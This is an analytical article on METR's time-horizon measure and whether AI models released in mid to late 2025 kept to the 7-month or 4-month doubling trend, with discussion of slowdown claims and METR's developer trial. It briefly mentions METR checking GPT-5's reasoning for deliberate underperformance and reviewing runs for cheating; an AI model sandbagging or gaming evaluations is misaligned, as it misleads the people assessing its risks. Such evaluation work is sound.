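# GPT-5, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and the time-horizon trend: were the AI models of mid to late 2025 on the line?

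## What a time horizon is, and the two lines drawn in March 2025

An AI model's time horizon measures how well it handles software work on its own. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled programmer an hour, with a better chance on shorter tasks and a worse one on longer ones. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its researchers reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time since 2024 might have been closer to four months.

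Between May and November 2025, Anthropic, Google, xAI and OpenAI released new models including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Observers disagreed over whether METR's results for them showed progress slowing, continuing on the old trend, or failing to accelerate as expected. The disagreement depends on fairly small differences between numbers, so it helps to know where the numbers come from.

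### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Models do badly on an ordinary AI benchmark when it is new, but a few years later the best models get nearly everything right, and the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explained that METR wanted a single scale on which it could place models from both 2019 and 2025, so it chose human working time.

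Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, each of which METR counts as eight hours. The other 66 are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them because the earliest models fail at anything longer (GPT-3 scores zero on HCAST). One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. An eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

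METR measured how long the tasks take by having skilled professionals do them, mostly contractors with about five years' experience. The paper draws on more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Rein explained that using the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable human time and used its researchers' estimates instead.

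Each model then tries each task about eight times. A language model by itself only produces text, so METR puts it inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and feeds the results back to it. METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a human level of performance.

The last step is to fit a curve of success against the logarithm of task length. For a task of length $t$, METR models the probability of success as

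$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI model, by choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and fails most likely. (Tasks from a large family of similar tasks count for less, so that no one family dominates.) When $t = h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. The same equation is easier to use as odds: the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$.

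Suppose $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1. On a 60-minute task the odds are 1 to 1. On a 15-minute task they are 60/15, or 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. On a four-hour task they are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. The 80% horizon of this imaginary model is therefore 15 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general rule:

$$\text{80\% horizon} = h \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

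With a steeper slope of 2, the same 60-minute model would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

Real models are close to this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR figures of about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. Those two values imply a slope of about 1.37, which in the formula gives the model a 97% chance on a four-minute task and a 12% chance on a four-hour one. These results are close to those in METR's plain-language announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, where the models of the time succeeded almost always on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours.

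The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon. Both are read from the same two-parameter curve, so if a model improves only at very hard tasks, its curve flattens and its 80% horizon can fall even though it has not got worse at anything. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought in the original work.

The method is related to item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, which estimates a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it. METR instead fixes the difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so that one model's result does not depend on which other models took the test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critical re-analysis of METR's data, identifies this external measure of difficulty as the key idea of the chart.

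METR also gives each horizon a 95% confidence interval. It resamples task families, tasks and runs from its data thousands of times, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the horizon changes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists an original estimate of 56 minutes, with an interval of 28 to 94 minutes. The interval is wide, but errors are largely correlated across models, because a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore have more confidence in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's time horizon.

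### What the number does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour time horizon are how long the tasks take a human, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the questions and answers in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer, so a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row still count as a one-hour task.

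The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a great deal. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could not safely hand over all work below the horizon, and some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

The human in the definition is also new to the job. Kwa and colleagues gave some real bug reports from METR's own code to both the people who maintained that code and outside contractors. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81, and overall the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower. The AI models succeeded about as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times. An hour on METR's scale may therefore be only a few minutes for someone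 who knows the code well.

The figure also doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the method to operating a computer by sight. Even within software, the tasks are tidier than real jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear success criteria or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. But models improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, which matters more for a trend than the level of performance does.

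### The 7-month line

The paper covers twelve frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, through GPT-3, GPT-3.5, versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 family, to o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4o, from May 2024, reached nine minutes, and o1, from December 2024, reached 39 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of these horizons against release dates and fitted a straight line, which represents exponential growth with a constant doubling time. METR fits the line only to record models, those whose horizon was the longest yet measured when they came out. In a later revision of the paper, which adds OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, this 7-month line has a doubling time of 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240. The exponential fits very well (it explains at least 96% of the variance), while a straight line on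 an ordinary scale and a hyperbola fit badly. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, but they double at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

Errors in the level of the trend line have little effect on its forecasts. METR pointed out in its announcement that if its tasks made every model look ten times better than it really is, the forecast dates would move by only about two years, because a factor of ten is a little over three doublings. An error in the slope would matter much more, and the data gave some reason to think the slope had changed.

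### The evidence for a faster pace from 2024

The record rose quickly, from nine minutes with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 56 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That is 2.6 doublings in nine and a half months, or one every 3.6 months.

Kwa and colleagues give more than one figure for this faster trend. In early work without the very short SWAA tasks, the time horizon of 2024 models doubled about every three months. With all three task collections, the doubling time for 2024 models is 143 days, or 4.7 months. The "4-month line" is a round number for this range. o3 was later above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). A forum comment on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* put the past year's doubling time at 3.5 months. The commenter guessed that this pace would last for well-defined tasks on which companies can train their models directly,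 while more realistic work would follow the slower line.

METR also tried its method on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and got a doubling time of around 70 days. This result is weaker support than it seems because the time estimates are unreliable. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who already knows the code, and their estimates for the easy problems were often much too low. Four problems they had put at under 15 minutes took METR's own testers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy problems makes the older, weaker models look worse than they were, so progress looks faster.

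A plausible cause for a real change was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. From 2024 the companies had been using it to train models to complete tasks that take many steps. Kwa and colleagues thought this would more likely than not keep growth above its old rate, but they said it could also be a one-time boost, after which growth would slow again.

The main weakness of the faster trend was that it rested on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025, by the paper's count. Its authors say that they have low confidence in the faster trend and that the difference between the two trends could be noise. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, counts six models and calls the original suggestion of a 3-to-5-month doubling time "pretty speculative". So in March 2025 METR had one well-supported line and a possible steeper one,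 and the next models would be evidence about which was right.

### What each line predicts for August and November 2025

A constant doubling time makes prediction easy. If a model has time horizon $H_0$ today and the doubling time is $D$, then the record after a time $t$ should be

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}$$

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, and METR originally estimated its time horizon at $H_0$ = 56 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 5.39 months later. On the 7-month line that is 0.77 of a doubling, which multiplies the horizon by 1.71. On the 4-month line it is 1.35 doublings, which multiplies it by 2.54. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November, the same calculation uses 8.80 months.

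| Date | Months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7-month line | 4-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | 5.39 | about 96 minutes | about 142 minutes |
| 19 November 2025 | 8.80 | about 134 minutes | about 257 minutes |

In August the lines are 45 minutes apart. By November they are about two hours apart, and the steeper line is nearly twice as high as the other.

These are not exactly METR's own lines. The calculation forces both of them through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a fitted line runs through the middle of all the record models and may pass above or below any one of them. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet happened to be 20% above METR's fitted line, every number in the table would be 20% higher than the fitted line would give for that date. An error in the starting value has the same effect. (METR's revised task suite of January 2026 puts the model at 60 minutes instead of 56, which would raise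 all four predictions by 7%.)

Further out, the two lines are years apart. Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as their landmark, which is about seven and a half doublings above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon would reach that length in mid-2029 if it doubled every seven months, which is also the paper's central estimate, and in August 2027 if it doubled every four.

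Forecasters were extending the trend in this way to predict when AI research would be automated. Kwa and colleagues thought this automation was likely to be substantial once time horizons reached tens of hours. According to METR, changing one assumption about how the growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050 in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

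## What METR measured for each model, May to November 2025

METR measured time horizons for ten well-known models that came out between 22 May and 19 November 2025. The models' results differ much more than the two trend lines do. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November, reached 173 minutes, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released two weeks earlier, reached 58 minutes.

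The 50% horizons in the table are METR's original measurements (TH1). METR listed most of them beside its revised ones in January 2026 but left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, so these three have no confidence interval here. Most release dates come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, and the date for gpt-oss-120b comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Both lines start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, as before. All horizons are in minutes, and a dash marks a missing figure.

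| Model | Release date (2025) | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | 7-month line | 4-month line | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 75 | 38–132 | – | 74 | 92 | no |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 86 | 44–144 | 21 | 74 | 92 | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 June | 39.5 | – | 9 | 78 | 100 | no |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 109 | 48–235 | 15 | 87 | 121 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 114 | 56–215 | – | 95 | 141 | for two days |
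| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | 45 | – | 7 | 95 | 141 | no |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 | 68–281 | 27 | 96 | 142 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 122 | 59–252 | 21 | 113 | 193 | no |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 58 | – | 12 | 128 | 239 | no |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 | 81–411 | 32 | 134 | 257 | yes |

### Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the larger Claude Opus 4 on the same day in May. Sonnet 4's time horizon of 75 minutes was almost exactly on the 7-month line, while Opus 4, at 86 minutes, was closer to the 4-month line. Opus 4's horizon was about 50% longer than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model three months earlier. Neither new model set a record, because OpenAI's o3 had already reached 94 minutes in April.

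Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse. METR tested the 5 June preview version and measured a horizon of just under 40 minutes, half of what the 7-month line gives for that date. OpenAI's o1 had reached about the same level six months earlier. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than o3 on Mathematical Olympiad problems, so its short horizon on METR's tasks, which cover a particular kind of work, doesn't mean it was a weak model in general.

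*AI models are outperforming expectations*, by the non-profit CivAI, argues that OpenAI probably leads because it is willing to release models that take many minutes to answer, which Google and Anthropic rarely do. This is a guess about the companies' unreleased models, and METR's data can test only part of it. METR plotted horizons against the number of tokens (fragments of text) each model could use, and concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to gain from a bigger allowance. So METR was probably not cutting Google's and Anthropic's models off too early, though a model that Google had trained to think for longer might still have done better.

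xAI's Grok 4 came out on 9 July and took the record with 109 minutes, 16% more than o3. That is a small margin for an estimate whose confidence interval runs from 48 to 235 minutes. Grok 4 was also less reliable than the models it overtook: its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, against 21 for both o3 and Opus 4.

### GPT-5 and the other August models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and METR estimated its time horizon at 114 minutes, slightly longer than Grok 4's. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Its horizon was 138 minutes (137 in METR's first report), 27% longer than Grok 4's and nearly 50% longer than o3's.

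OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b that week, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Its horizon was 45 minutes, about a third of GPT-5's. Within three days, OpenAI had released one model close to the 4-month line and another with a horizon less than half of what the 7-month line gives.

METR examined GPT-5 much more closely than most of the others. METR normally tests a model after release. It says it first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix trivial faults. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite, about 1,000 runs in all, and people review the runs that look like cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR added Grok 4's result eleven days after the model came out.

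OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 before its release so that METR could assess whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how, in addition to its usual tests, METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose, and had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR also said in the report that autonomous abilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

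### Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September. Anthropic said it had seen the model work on a complex task for more than 30 hours, while METR estimated its time horizon at 122 minutes. These figures don't conflict, because a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs. Its estimated time horizon was shorter than the one for GPT-5 in August and only a little above the 7-month line.

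The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. METR estimated its horizon at 58 minutes, about what Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached more than eight months earlier. METR ran the model through Novita AI, an outside hosting company. For open models, METR has to find a provider that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, so the result depends partly on the provider.

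GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November, is a version of GPT-5.1 for programming. METR again had access before the release, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier evaluation, mainly because of a technical difference in how the scaffold had to call the model. Going beyond 5 million tokens made only a modest difference. METR also tried other scaffolds and other ways of treating cheating, but left these out of its main estimate.

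That first estimate was 162 minutes, with a confidence interval of 75 to 350. By January 2026, METR's TH1 figure for the model was 173 minutes. Several other estimates also rose, including Sonnet 4.5's from 113 minutes to 122 and Opus 4's from 80 to 86. These changes are small compared with the confidence intervals and don't alter the order of the leading models, but they do affect comparisons with the lines. Sonnet 4.5 is exactly on the 7-month line at 113 minutes and 8% above it at 122.

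### Which models count towards the trend

METR fits its trend only to record models, meaning those with a longer time horizon than every model released before them. It counts 17 records among the 33 models in the TH1 data. Applying this rule to METR's models in order of release, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, gives 17 records if Opus 4.1 is included and 16 if it is not. METR's trend therefore presumably includes Opus 4.1, even though GPT-5 overtook it after two days. The records from May to November 2025 that lasted longer were Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

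The rule makes sense for a trend meant to track the best available AI. Companies also release models that are cheap, small or free to download, and those models are poor evidence of the limit of what is possible. An average over all releases would fall whenever companies released more small models, even if the best ones were improving as quickly as ever.

It also means that a chart of the trend shows a selected group of models. The four record models in the table, including Opus 4.1, were on average 29% above the 7-month line, while all ten models were on average 9% below it. (Both averages are geometric means, which suit quantities that grow by multiplication.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking each reached about half the line's value or slightly less. A version of DeepSeek's R1 from 28 May, which is not in the table, reached 32 minutes and was further below the line. It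 is fair to say that the record models clustered around the lines, but the models of 2025 as a whole did not.

Fitting the trend only to record-setting models also favors models that got lucky estimates. If METR happens to overestimate one model and underestimate another that is equally good, only the first gets into the fit. Much of the error in METR's estimates is common to all models, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. When METR ran Sonnet 4.5 again on the same tasks with different evaluation software, it got 164 minutes, which is longer than GPT-5's original 138.

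The other effect is that a series of records can never go down. When progress stalls, no new points appear, and the fitted line stays where it was until the next record. Sonnet 4.5, for example, came out almost eight weeks after GPT-5 with a shorter horizon, so it has no influence on the trend.

A record also covers only the models METR has tested. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete list of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess risk. It publishes results only for publicly available models, so the best models inside the companies may have been ahead of the record throughout the period.

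### The record models against the two lines

Grok 4 was 25% above the 7-month line and 10% below the 4-month line. GPT-5 was closer to the 4-month line than any other model in the table, 3% below it and about 44% above the 7-month line. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was nearer the middle, 29% above the 7-month line and 33% below the 4-month line. With METR's first estimate, it was 21% above and 37% below.

METR made the same comparison for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max using its own fitted trends instead of lines through Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result fell between the two predictions and inside the 95% range of both. METR called the model an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5.

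From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the record rose by 25% in three and a half months, compared with 40% for the 7-month line and 81% for the 4-month line. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was above the 7-month line only because GPT-5 had been so far above it. But the difference between two models is weak evidence about a trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 broke the record again five days later.

Another way to state these results is in months. A model whose horizon is $r$ times the value of the 7-month line has arrived early by

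$$7 \times \log_2 r \ \text{months}$$

This makes Grok 4 about 2.3 months early, GPT-5 3.7 months and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 2.6 months. CivAI made a similar comparison and found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max all arrived one to three months ahead of a curve that doubles every 7 months. The lead depends on how high the line is drawn. The first version of METR's March paper had o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the long-run trend, so a line that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet is higher than METR's fitted line at that point. The new models would have been further ahead of METR's line.

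On either count, the record models were ahead of the 7-month line throughout, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead in November was smaller than GPT-5's in August.

### The 80% horizon barely moved

The 80% horizons are less impressive. o3 and Opus 4 both had 80% horizons of about 20 minutes in the spring. METR reported 26 minutes for GPT-5 in August and about 30 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. (The later TH1 figures in the table are a minute or two higher.) Growth from 21 minutes in April to 32 in November corresponds to a doubling time of about a year. The uncertainty is large here too, with a confidence interval of 9 to 80 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

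The two lines can also be drawn for the 80% horizon, because it doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon in the data up to March 2025. The following values start from METR's estimate of around 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon.

| Model | 80% horizon | 7-month line | 4-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27 minutes | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 32 minutes | 36 minutes | 69 minutes |

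At 80%, GPT-5 is on the 7-month line, whereas at 50% it was almost on the 4-month line. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is below both lines. If the starting value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 20 minutes, the figure that *The Ineliminable Anchor* quotes, both models would be below the 7-month line.

The difference comes from the slope of METR's curves. Rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon gives the slope as

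$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log(\text{50\% horizon} \,/\, \text{80\% horizon})}$$

This comes to 0.92 for o3, 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.82 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curves were getting flatter, which means the newer models gained more on long tasks than on short ones. According to the curves, the chance of success on a four-hour task rises from 30% for o3 to 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while on a 15-minute task it rises only from 85% to 88%.

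Grok 4 had a flatter curve than any of these, with a slope of 0.70. In METR's fit, its curve crosses Opus 4's at about 48 minutes, with Grok 4 more likely to succeed on longer tasks and Opus 4 on shorter ones. Which model was ahead in July therefore depends on the success rate used to compare them.

Some of the flattening may come from the method rather than the models. METR found in 2026 that its curve is very sensitive to results on the easiest tasks. If a strong model fails a few tasks that take seconds or minutes, the fitted curve becomes shallower everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. For the recent models in that analysis, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

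Applied in full to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, changes of that size would give a 50% horizon of 112 minutes, below the 7-month line, and an 80% horizon of 64 minutes, close to the 4-month line. Growth would then look faster at 80% than at 50%. The estimates should not be corrected this way, because the percentages are upper limits and a different curve would also move Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where both lines start. But the choice of curve partly explains both the slow growth at 80% and the faster growth at 50%.

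## The view that GPT-5 showed progress slowing

On METR's measure, GPT-5 set a record and came close to the 4-month line, but many people who tried it in August 2025 concluded that AI progress was levelling off. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* (2025), a newsletter article from the day after the launch, quotes François Fleuret of Meta as seeing a "plateau". The fullest versions of the argument came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, and Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University.

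### The case Marcus and Newport made

OpenAI itself had raised expectations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence. At GPT-5's launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

Two days later Marcus, in *GPT-5* (2025), compared these promises with what users were finding. The model still broke the rules of chess and made mistakes about the parts of objects in images. It was barely better than Grok 4, which was a month old, and did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. On the betting site Polymarket, OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. Marcus wrote that GPT-5, unlike GPT-3 and GPT-4, did not look like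 a radical advance on the model before it.

Marcus's explanation is that neural networks generalise poorly to problems unlike those in their training data. He reported this weakness in much simpler networks in 1998, and he cited a new Arizona State University study that found it in the step-by-step reasoning of language models. He accepted that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative improvement. He uses "hitting a wall" to mean real progress in some respects and none in others. A rising time horizon therefore does not refute him, because software tasks could be one of the areas where models were still improving.

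*What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), Newport's essay for *The New Yorker*, starts from a 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, which found that language models improve predictably as their size, data and computing power grow. According to Newport's blog post of the same title, OpenAI achieved the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 by enlarging pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, but some time after GPT-4, larger pretraining runs began to bring smaller gains. From late 2024 the companies turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On his account, models such as o1 gained on specific benchmarks but made no large leap in practical ability.

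GPT-5 is weak evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI did not train it with a much bigger run. Transformer quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, as saying that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times the pretraining compute of its predecessor and that GPT-5 did not. Altman said OpenAI had focused on usefulness and low cost.

In *GPT-5* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford guessed from the speed of GPT-5's answers that it was built on something smaller than GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI had released in February. He thought OpenAI might have chosen the smaller model for speed. But if the larger base had not helped, he wrote, that would strongly suggest that pretraining no longer gave sufficient returns. He also doubted that OpenAI would have enough computing power before the end of the year for a model using ten times the compute of GPT-4.5. Newport could therefore have been right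 about pretraining, but the launch did not settle the question. Companies also had other ways to improve a model, including reinforcement learning and giving it more time to think.

The remaining argument for a slowdown was that users had not noticed the gains. Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies say the 2025 models were much more useful than the 2024 ones. This is one critic's impression, unsupported by a survey, and METR had better evidence on the same point.

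### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR between February and June 2025, which they reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

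Each developer listed real bugs and features they planned to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. Because the tasks were fixed before the coin flip, AI could not make the developers look more productive merely by producing more code.

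The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and METR's regression corrects for this. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

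METR examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and much of the relevant knowledge was not written down. The AI tools were also unreliable, with developers accepting fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to use it where it didn't help. But METR said that people working on small new projects or in unfamiliar code might well work faster with AI.

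The trial supports the sceptics on how useful the tools were in early 2025. It can't show that progress was slowing, because it measured one group of tools in one period, before GPT-5 existed. It also undermines arguments based on users' impressions, whether they favour AI or not, because the developers thought the tools were helping them when the tools were hindering them.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

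The trial result was hard to reconcile with a time horizon of about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, since many of the trial's tasks took people about that long. METR's *Research Update* (2025), published on 12 August, examined whether METR's way of scoring tasks could explain the discrepancy. METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average.

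The agent's code passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). This is about what the model's time horizon would predict. With a horizon of 55 minutes and a slope of 1.37, METR's curve also gives 38% for a 1.3-hour task, though the exact match is luck.

METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, and none was good enough to merge into the project as submitted. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting or similar rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original developer had taken to do the whole task.

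The sample is very small, both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR made little effort to improve the agent's performance. But the result suggests that models could improve faster on benchmarks than on the parts of a job that only a person can judge. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks tend to use the same kind of task.

### The reply from the time-horizon data

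Marcus's comparison with earlier generations can be checked against METR's original measurements (TH1), which put GPT-3 at about 9 seconds, GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 at 138 minutes. If the time horizon grows from $H_1$ to $H_2$ in $t$ months, the doubling time is

$$D = \frac{t}{\log_2(H_2/H_1)}$$

GPT-3 dates from late May 2020, GPT-4 from 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 from 7 August 2025.

| Step | Growth in horizon | Doublings | Months | Doubling time |
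|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36 times | 5.17 | 33.5 | 6.5 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 26 times | 4.68 | 28.8 | 6.2 months |

The second step, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, was slightly smaller but took less time. If the horizon had kept doubling every 6.5 months after GPT-4, it would have reached about 118 minutes by the time GPT-5 came out. If the doubling time had lengthened to 13 months, the horizon would have reached only 25 minutes, which is shorter than o1's in 2024.

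The small difference between the two rates is within the uncertainty of GPT-4's estimate. GPT-4 ends one step and starts the other, and the confidence interval for its time horizon runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. At any value above about 5.9 minutes, the second step is slower than the first. At the top of the interval, the doubling times would be 5.5 months for the first step and 7.7 months for the second. The two steps also rest largely on different tasks. GPT-3's horizon comes from METR's tasks of a few seconds, while GPT-5's depends on tasks that take people hours. The figures rule out a collapse in the growth rate on METR's tasks, but not a mild slowdown. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt claimed only that an expected acceleration had not come.

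### Why the second step felt smaller

OpenAI released GPT-4 a year after GPT-3.5, which had a time horizon of 36 seconds. GPT-4's horizon was nine times as long, so that one release accounted for 3.2 of the 5.2 doublings between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The 4.7 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 were spread over more releases, with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each adding a part. The horizon had already doubled 4.1 times by the release of o3 in April 2025, so someone who switched from o3 to GPT-5 in August saw about half a doubling.

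OpenAI's choice of names added to the impression that progress was slowing. Wildeford mentions a rumour that OpenAI had considered giving the name GPT-5 to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, and argues that o1 deserved it because it introduced models that reason at length before they answer. If OpenAI had called o1 GPT-5, the model released in August 2025 would have looked like a routine update.

Many users also did not get the full model. GPT-5 combines a quick model with a slower reasoning model, and a router chooses between them. Wildeford estimated that 98% of ChatGPT's users did not pay, and as far as he could tell, the free version did not offer extended thinking. These users rarely saw the abilities that gave GPT-5 a time horizon of over two hours.

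### Benchmark progress and practical use

The time-horizon data contradict the claim that models had stopped improving at software tasks, but they don't rule out that the improvement was of little practical use, because METR scores most of its tasks automatically. Practical ability grows as fast as the benchmark results if the share of passing code that people can use stays constant, and more slowly if that share falls.

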